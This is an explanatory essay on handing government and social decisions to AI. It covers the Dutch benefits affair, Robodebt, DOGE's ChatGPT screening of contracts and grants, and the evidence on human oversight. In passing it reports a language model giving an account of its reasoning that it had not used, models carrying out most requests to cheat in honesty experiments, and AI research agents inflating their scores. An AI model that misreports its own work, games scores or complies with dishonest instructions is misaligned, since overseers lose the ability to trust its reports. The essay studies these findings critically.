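Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the war crimes case, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. So people who receive a judge's reasons may not learn why they lost either.

The law can still demand true reasons. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that US agencies must give the reasons on which they actually acted, and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. Courts enforce such requirements partly because they often lack the expertise to judge whether an agency's decision was right. It is hard to tell whether a language model meets this requirement, since Claude described a method of addition that it hadn't used. Posner makes the same objection to AI judges in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

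However, true reasons for a decision can be given without understanding. A points score can show exactly which facts counted and by how much, but it can't respond to an argument that one of those facts should count differently in a particular case. In the same lecture, Posner said that even if a case is so close that it comes down to chance, he would want a person to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it".

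Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that an AI decision can wrong someone even if the best human experts would have decided the same way. Her argument can be put like this:

1. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles owe the people they decide about recognition respect, which is the respect due to every person as a moral equal.
2. In a grave decision, this requires someone who appreciates what is at stake for this particular person to make the decision and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
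3. AI systems cannot bear the moral weight of a decision.
4. Therefore, leaving a grave decision to an AI system denies the person respect, even if the decision is correct.

She adds that officials who have to apply a law to real people keep asking whether it is a good law, and that this habit may fade if machines apply the law for them.

The second premise is the most doubtful. A judge who gets through forty bail hearings in a morning may not feel the weight of any of them, so the argument also counts against many human decisions. Susienka could accept this and say that courts should do better. But her claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability goes too far, since a doctor doesn't show a patient more respect by ignoring her high risk of a stroke.

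Following this argument could also lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10 of every 100 people who deserve a benefit, and a model wrongly refuses only 5. Keeping the officials may show respect to all 100, but it leaves 5 more of them without money they should have received. Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes choose the model, and that people who have suffered from biased officials might prefer it. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would let public debate settle which ones. This position is reasonable, but it treats dignity as one consideration to weigh against accuracy, so it doesn't justify a general ban on AI decisions.

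### When understanding matters

Understanding matters most when people disagree about the goal of a decision. If they agree that bail should prevent missed court dates, they can compare a program's results with a judge's and keep whichever does better. They can't settle how much an injured passenger should receive this way, because choosing a measure of success already means taking a side in the dispute.

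Understanding also matters when unusual cases come up often or when mistakes in them do serious harm. If all mistakes are equally bad, a formula that fails only on the two cases in a hundred that nobody foresaw is still better than an official who gets ten wrong. But the official may be the better choice if one of the formula's two mistakes is to leave a child with a violent parent.

Good feedback can partly make up for a lack of understanding, since people can correct a system once they see its errors. Bail courts find out what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Asylum offices may get no feedback at all. When feedback is this weak, a bad proxy can stay in use for years unless someone understands the cases well enough to suspect it.

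Finally, understanding matters when the decision-maker owes people reasons. A woman who loses her benefit needs to know what counted against her, and needs someone to consider her reply, even if nobody expected it.

An asylum claim has all four features, but the choice of which defendants should get a text message about their court date has almost none of them. A court could reasonably use a program that understands nothing to make that choice.

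## What has happened when institutions handed social decisions to machines?

In the best-documented failures of automation in government, harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings did more damage than any machine's lack of understanding. The two largest, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt, did not involve language models. In 2025, US officials used language models to identify contracts and research grants to consider cancelling. The models misread many cases, but it is less clear how often this changed the outcome. One way to judge how much harm came from a lack of understanding is to imagine a system that understood every case perfectly but worked under the same law, orders and appeals process, and to exclude any harm it would still have done.

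### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their benefits and told them to repay the full amount, sometimes over minor mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk classification model to help choose which childcare benefit applications to investigate. The model learned from earlier cases and scored each application on how likely it was to be wrong, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship, and that officials got no explanation of why a case had scored highly. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported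 that the tax office also singled out about 11,000 families with dual nationality. Officials could not tell from a score whether a parent had lied or had filled in a form badly, or what repayment would do to the family.

The debts were so large because of how officials and judges read the law. If a family received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share of the costs, the tax office could demand the whole €9,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family from whom the tax office wanted €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Fines mounted from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up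 in the affair, though that figure includes any children they would have removed anyway.

Many people could have stopped this. The National Ombudsman had published warnings about the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010, and he told a parliamentary inquiry that acting on them would have prevented a lot of suffering, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). An MP who had spent three years exposing the affair complained to DutchNews.nl that there was no mechanism for telling politicians when a law they had passed was failing. The government resigned in January 2021. Three years later the inquiry concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public, that the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was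 "blind to the people"* (2024). By then 722 families had asked for help over children in care. Thirty had obtained longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were back home.

Better understanding could have prevented a good deal of harm, because a perfect judge of honesty would have spared the parents whom the tax office wrongly accused of fraud. But under the same rules, a family that had made a small mistake would still have had to repay everything. The tax office also began treating families harshly years before it used the model. A witness at the 2023 hearings said of the decisions, "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision." The model helps explain whom the tax office investigated more than how it then treated them.

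### Averaging a year's income

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a simple averaging rule rather than a model that learned from data. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had a figure for the whole year. The government's computers spread that figure evenly over the 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not prove it wrong, the government claimed a debt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the claims went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people sometimes needed payslips that were years old.

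For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lose her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of $600 each time. With simplified rates, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The tax office records her yearly income as 13 × 2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150. The rule therefore treats $450 of each payment as an overpayment, and she gets a bill for 13 × 450 = $5,850 although she owes nothing.

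The same rule gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Three-quarters of those affected received Newstart or Youth Allowance. Between 20% and 40% of people on these payments had earnings while receiving them, according to an analysis in The Conversation. If the others reported honestly, any income in their tax records came from another part of the year, and averaging spread it into fortnights when they earned nothing.

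No program could have corrected this calculation from the yearly figure alone, because an income of $26,000 fits both a steady job and half a year's work. A system that understood casual work would have requested better evidence or dropped the claim, and so would an official who was free to do so. The scheme instead left the people who received the bills to find the evidence.

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the scheme continued even though a tribunal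 had repeatedly struck down the use of averaging and oversight agencies had held several inquiries. The tribunal's decisions cancelled individual debts without changing the rule for everyone else.

Australia's Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement the following year. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had been told what was wrong with the method and kept using it. Very little of the harm came from a machine failing to understand something.

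### Contracts marked "munchable"

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. By his second day he had a program that used OpenAI models to label contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them. The investigative news organisation ProPublica later obtained the code and its results.

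The program gave the models only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and no information about how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases had the right figures. Lavingia had told the models to spare "direct patient care". The VA later canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencer that researchers used to develop cancer treatments.

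That doesn't prove the label caused any cancellation. The VA said its staff reviewed every decision several times, and Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." But VA employees told reporters they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. The number of cancelled contracts is also uncertain. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 and found significant errors in the VA's lists, ProPublica reported.

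Lavingia used old, cheap models, and a current one that read whole contracts would probably get most of their values right. But even a model that read the gene sequencer contract perfectly might have flagged it, because maintaining a laboratory machine isn't direct patient care. Someone who knew how a hospital works would have questioned the instruction itself. According to ProPublica, neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to make such judgments.

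### Grants and a 120-character answer

The most detailed evidence about a language model in a public decision comes from a lawsuit in which the government had to hand over its spreadsheets. In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars and institutions. President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated their grants for any connection with DEI and marked some as "not applicable".

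Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no background in the humanities, then looked for reasons to cancel those too. He had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". Next he pasted the short descriptions into ChatGPT. As the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) recounts, he asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and told ChatGPT to answer yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

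ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation mentioned only the industry's influence on officials, and ended with "#DEI". It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which it said promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

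Judge Colleen McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of the question is enough to explain some of the answers. A project to digitise African-American newspapers does relate to diversity in some way, and "at all" sets a low bar for a yes. Such a project is also the kind of work that Congress created the NEH to support, since the agency's founding law mentions "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". The answer about plastics is wrong even given that wording. Nobody seems to have published the results of running these descriptions through a model from late 2026.

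More accurate answers from ChatGPT would probably have saved few of the grants, because it seems mostly to have supplied reasons for a choice that people had already made. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97% of them. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the NEH, asked Fox to keep any project whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. Another senior NEH official testified that the two had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

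The grant holders never saw those reasons. Their letters cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, and invited "only urgent questions". DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name on the letters, and McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. One grant holder said she had arranged leave from Howard University and given up other funding because she was counting on the money. When she and others sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned an AI tool. It produced about 3,700 more after the court found the first set incomplete.

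In May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful and unconstitutional and permanently blocked them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The government had argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. "The government cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT," she wrote, as quoted in the Miami Herald.

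### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). A government agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026).

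There is no sign that Diella has decided any tenders. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building its new procurement system. The government's account of his speech, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, adds that humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by what appears to be autumn 2027 (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

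Even a system that understood every bid would leave much of the corruption problem unsolved, because it could still choose the wrong company if corrupt officials had written the requirements to favor that company. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The alleged scheme did not involve Diella's own development, and the investigation continues.

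Diella does seem to have done some good in a more limited role. It helps people apply online for government documents and appointments, which used to require bribes, according to a New York Times report that Alfapress reposted. Most of the benefit probably comes from removing the official who could ask for money, which an ordinary website could also do.

### Matching refugees with places

The evidence of benefit is better for a program that matches refugees with places to live, which Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018. It is not a language model either. The program learned from the records of earlier refugees how the chances of finding work in each place varied with age, education and other characteristics. It then assigned new arrivals so that as many as possible would find jobs, within each place's capacity.

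Suppose one refugee, who speaks French, has a 40% chance of finding a job in Geneva and a 20% chance in Zurich, while another has a 30% chance in either city. If each city has one place, sending the French speaker to Geneva and the other to Zurich gives an expected 0.7 jobs, compared with 0.5 for the reverse. The second refugee's chances are the same either way. Bansak and his colleagues estimated that a program that matches refugees to places this way would have raised employment among past arrivals by roughly 40% in the United States and 70% in Switzerland. These estimates came from old records, so the gains in practice could be smaller. A job is also only a proxy for a good life in a new country, and some refugees might rather live near relatives.

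The program was still used in much easier conditions than the Dutch risk model. It assigned places to people the authorities had already agreed to settle, so a poor prediction might leave someone without a job but would not affect their right to stay, and nobody had to answer an accusation. Officials could also see later who had found work. The American health-care program that worked better after people changed what it predicted also selected people to help. Robodebt and the Dutch model selected people to pursue, and their mistakes harmed families who had little money to contest them.

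### Why scandals are a poor guide to failure rates

We can't tell from these cases how often automated decisions go wrong, because journalists report failures more often than successes. Rama used this argument in his November speech to defend Albania's procurement record. One operation that kills a patient becomes a scandal, he said, while 60,000 successful operations a year go unreported. The argument is correct, though he has an obvious interest in making it. Suppose 100 agencies use models and 10 of them fail badly. If journalists report eight of the failures and three of the 90 successes, then about 73% of the cases the public hears about are failures, though the true rate is 10%.

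The true failure rate could also be higher than it looks, because failures can stay hidden. ChatGPT's role in the grant cancellations came out in full only because the grant holders had organisations that could sue. A model that wrongly turned down one claimant in 20 for a small benefit might never attract a lawyer or a reporter.

Case studies also rarely include a fair comparison. Dutch officials were ruining families before they had a risk model, and the number they ruined afterward doesn't show how many they would have ruined without it. The New York bail study could include one partly because its researchers had records of ordinary cases as well as disastrous ones.

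## Can human oversight make up for what the systems lack?

Human oversight means letting people examine, question, change or stop what an AI system does. It can catch some errors, but it is much less reliable than many laws assume. In experiments, people often accept a machine's bad advice and reject its good advice, and the more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. People who hand a decision to a machine also tend to feel less responsible for the result. European and American rules give reviewers some information and authority, but none of the main ones guarantees them time to review decisions.

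### What a reviewer needs

A benefits officer might have to sign off 100 of a model's decisions in a day but have time to read only 20 of the files properly. If the model is wrong in five of the 100 cases and she picks files at random, she will find one of the errors on average. If she knows that the model tends to go wrong when medical records are missing, and 20 files have that gap, she may find all five in the same time. Knowing where a system fails can therefore save a reviewer several days of reading. This knowledge is hard to acquire because a model's errors often don't follow the patterns she knows from her colleagues' mistakes.

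A human reviewer also needs information and authority. If she sees only the model's summary of a file, she can't notice what it left out. If her manager treats every override as a delay, she will rarely override the model, even if the rules allow it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that a reviewer needs a reason to disagree and has to be thinking about the case, or she will quickly approve whatever the machine proposes.

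Even a careful reviewer can make decisions worse. Suppose every case ends in a yes or a no. Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*). If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and she corrects 60% of its errors, she must overturn fewer than one in 15 of its correct decisions. If the model is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit falls to about one in 80.

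*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes the same difficulty as one of the "ironies of automation", a phrase from the 1980s. Organisations usually bring in a machine because it does a task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its work.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Green reports that police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

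Even a little extra effort can discourage people from correcting an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An agency creates this kind of extra work when it requires a written reason for every override but not for every approval.

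But people don't always defer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists, who were generally reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent. It seemed to make the bias more severe, but there were too few cases to be sure. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant. Green cites evidence that they also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, so their discretion can add bias instead of removing it.

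In one study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received recommendations from an AI about whom to hire or lend to. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

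This finding is compatible with the EU Policy Lab's (2024) earlier report that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, since people who pay little attention to any advice will treat good and bad advice alike. What looks like blind trust may therefore be inattention, and telling the professionals to trust the AI less would not have solved the problem. They needed a way to identify unfair recommendations, which is hard when judging one applicant at a time because discrimination often shows only in the pattern across many applicants.

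### Why people and machines can do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. The combination usually beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

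Two tasks from one of these experiments show what made the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks, people saw the AI's prediction and made the final choice. Those looking at birds knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes. On their own, those reading hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they were presumably also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. Across the experiments, too, combining people and AI helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where they were worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

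Agencies may not know in advance whether the AI or the person will do better, so this finding doesn't show that they should simply use the better one. The results also varied widely, and most of the experiments predate today's language models. In nearly all of them, the AI and the person each decided the whole case. Only three divided the work in advance, giving each the parts it did best. Those three had slightly better results on average, but they are far too few to settle whether dividing the work helps.

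### Doctors with language models

The newer evidence comes mainly from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The third, from 2026, compared asking the AI first with asking it for a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis, but the doctor and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

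In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing a model's sources helps. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

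The published counts imply that the model was right about 87.5% of the time, so these doctors would have scored higher by copying every answer. Most of the difference came from doctors keeping their own wrong answers when the model was right. The more worrying result is that when the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

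These numbers are small, and sources may have been most misleading on hard questions, where doctors were already less sure. Still, a benefits office could easily have the same problem. A model might refuse a claim and cite a real paragraph of the regulations that doesn't apply to the claimant. The citation would help an officer spot the mistake if they knew the exceptions and had time to read the paragraph, but it might reassure an officer who lacked that knowledge and time.

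Researchers could count the errors in these tasks because all of them had agreed correct answers. Nobody can score a reviewer's overrides this way in a dispute over what is best for a child. The reviewer may also be there to hear the parents' objections and answer for the result, and none of these experiments measured how well people do that.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer wants the right result. But delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

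One group of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in different ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| Choosing example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
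| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write down the lie, but with the dial they could ask for profit without saying how the program should get it. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the far end, counted as honest. People who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, so the effect doesn't depend on how they defined honesty.

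In a third experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and such requests were no more common with models than with people. In a fourth, on reporting income for tax, they were slightly more common with models. Models and people differed more in how often they complied. Across the two experiments, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax task. The most effective way to stop the models was an explicit ban at the end of the user's message; general reminders about honesty were less effective. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often. The results of the first two experiments are less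 likely to go out of date, because they measured what people asked for.

A minister might hesitate to write the rule "bill people for income they did not earn that fortnight", but could tell a system to "maximise recovered overpayments" with a clear conscience. Staff told to carry out such an order could refuse or complain. Officials in past scandals often did neither, but replacing them with a system removes that possibility.

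### Feeling less responsible

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the other person a payment code. About 35% did, even though it made the experiment take much longer. They gave significantly less than the others. Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did might have been stingier to begin with, but people with a generous disposition were more likely to involve it. So were people who thought the AI bore more responsibility. Both findings fit the explanation that involving ChatGPT eased participants' consciences.

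People may also delegate when they have nothing to gain. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some could pass the choice to another participant, and others to an AI. In the first study, 17% of those who could pass it to the AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could pass it to a person. In a larger study with German and American participants, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

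When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, people were more willing to pass the choice to the AI and less willing to pass it to a person. They also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions higher if they had the option of using it and the donation was real, at 2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting a machine when they want to avoid making a choice. The difference is small, and most participants still decided for themselves. The AI was also a small network trained on other participants' choices, not a language model, though participants didn't know this.

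Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, list several reasons why delegation might make wrongdoing easier. It distances people from those they harm, lets them avoid finding out how the machine gets its results, and gives them something else to blame. But people can delegate good acts too, for instance by automating regular donations so that they aren't tempted to skip one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more prosocial behaviour when people delegate in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough. Choosing a program beforehand may help people stick to a generous plan.

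A reviewer may feel less responsible for a decision a machine has already made, and so check it less. Other people may still hold her responsible. Bonnefon and colleagues report that when a partly automated car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver most.

### Many people, few models

Some effects of delegation appear only when many people rely on the same few models, so nobody reviewing a single decision could notice them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that decisions will become more uniform, and that people will lose the habit of independent judgment and absorb a model's values without realizing it.

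Uniform decisions can do harm even if each one is more accurate. If 1,000 good applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them independently, about eight will be rejected by all three. If the employers instead adopt the same model, which wrongly rejects only 10%, each employer makes half as many mistakes, but all three reject the same 100 good applicants. Employers can't fully avoid this by buying from different companies, because different models often make the same errors. Early evidence suggests that writing is also becoming more uniform, as AI can improve one person's work while making different people's work more alike.

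The loss of independent judgment is harder to assess, since almost nobody has studied how repeated delegation to language models affects people's judgment. Green notes that automating part of a job can weaken the skills a person needs for the rest. An officer who has approved a model's decisions for five years may struggle to assess a claim without the model, and a new officer may never have learned how. Oversight would then get worse even if the rules stayed the same.

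There is some evidence that people absorb values this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as fairness to the defendant, even though they were free to disagree with the score.

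Future models may learn from the words and choices of people whom earlier models influenced. Developers can try to keep AI-written text out of training data, but that won't help if AI has already influenced the people who write the rest.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno admit that the evidence for actual delegation is thin, and propose watching what people do when a model's advice conflicts with their own view or an expert's, and whether they look for other information. They also say that AI advice can improve poor decisions, suggest options people had not considered, and provide expertise when no professional is available or affordable. It might also make decisions more varied if it gives more people access to information. Whether a tenant facing eviction is better off with a chatbot depends on whether she would otherwise have had a lawyer or nobody. If richer people use AI alongside professionals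 while poorer people use it instead of professionals, poorer people will bear most of the risk of bad advice.

### What the law secures

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably, and that they can do harm by making a bad system look safe and shifting blame to the staff who use it. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

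Green's evidence shows that human oversight is unreliable but sometimes works. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they reached a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's.

The best-known rule of the first kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, they can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Green objects that an agency can avoid the rule by having an official sign every decision, and that the right to ask for a person helps only those who know about it and can wait.

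The EU's Court of Justice has since made the rule harder to avoid. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions, but in December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract, the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

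Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override it or stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits, jobs, credit and asylum.

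These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028, according to *AI Act*, a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

American administrative law deals with a similar problem, since legislators and judges often know less than the agencies they oversee. Caputo draws lessons from it for using AI to govern AI, and some also apply to decisions about individuals. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. By that standard, the DOGE employee who asked ChatGPT about DEI without defining the term delegated badly. Courts can require an agency to give its true reasons and check whether it considered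 all the evidence. Agencies must usually invite public comment on new rules, which can give officials local knowledge they lack.

Caputo argues that such procedures can partly make up for a lack of understanding. That is plausible for general rules, where the people affected can object before the rules take effect. It is less convincing for individual decisions made with a language model, which can give respectable reasons for a result it reached in some other way.

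| Rule | Time | Information | Authority | Sense of where the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | An explanation for the person affected | Yes, if someone asks for a review | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Partly, through knowledge of the system's limits |
| US administrative law | No | Reasons and evidence, mainly for courts | Yes, for courts | Partly, through public comment |

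None of these rules limits how many cases a reviewer can be assigned. An agency could train its officers, explain the system to them and let them overrule it, and still require each of them to sign 100 decisions a day.

None of them clearly requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, either. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their oversight works, and to win public approval, before using an algorithm for important decisions. An agency could collect this evidence by adding some decisions it knows are wrong to an officer's daily pile and counting how many she finds. If she has time to read one file in five and finds one planted error in five, she is choosing which files to read no better than chance.

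## Can research run largely by AI lose sight of what society wants from it?

Research run largely by AI could lose sight of its social goals, because AI systems do best at tasks people can score, and a score can be a poor measure of a goal. Nobody has shown this happening to a whole field, but in two tests from 2026, AI agents inflated their scores or settled for results that didn't answer the researchers' question.

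### From a social goal to a score

A health ministry might pay for research on insomnia because it wants tired people to be able to work, drive and enjoy their lives. Researchers have to make several choices to turn that goal into an experiment. They could look for a new pill or study the effects of night shifts. They could test a pill on healthy students or on nurses who have slept badly for years. They also have to decide how much risk of addiction is acceptable and what counts as success. Minutes of sleep in a laboratory are easy to measure, but a pill could add 40 minutes a night and still leave people drowsy all day.

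The worry about automated research can be put like this:

1. Research serves social goals through choices of question, method, acceptable risk and what counts as success.
2. Automated research tends to optimise what people can score.
3. A score can part from the goal it stands for.
4. If people no longer follow the work, nobody will notice when this happens.
5. Therefore, research run largely by AI could drift away from social goals without anyone noticing.

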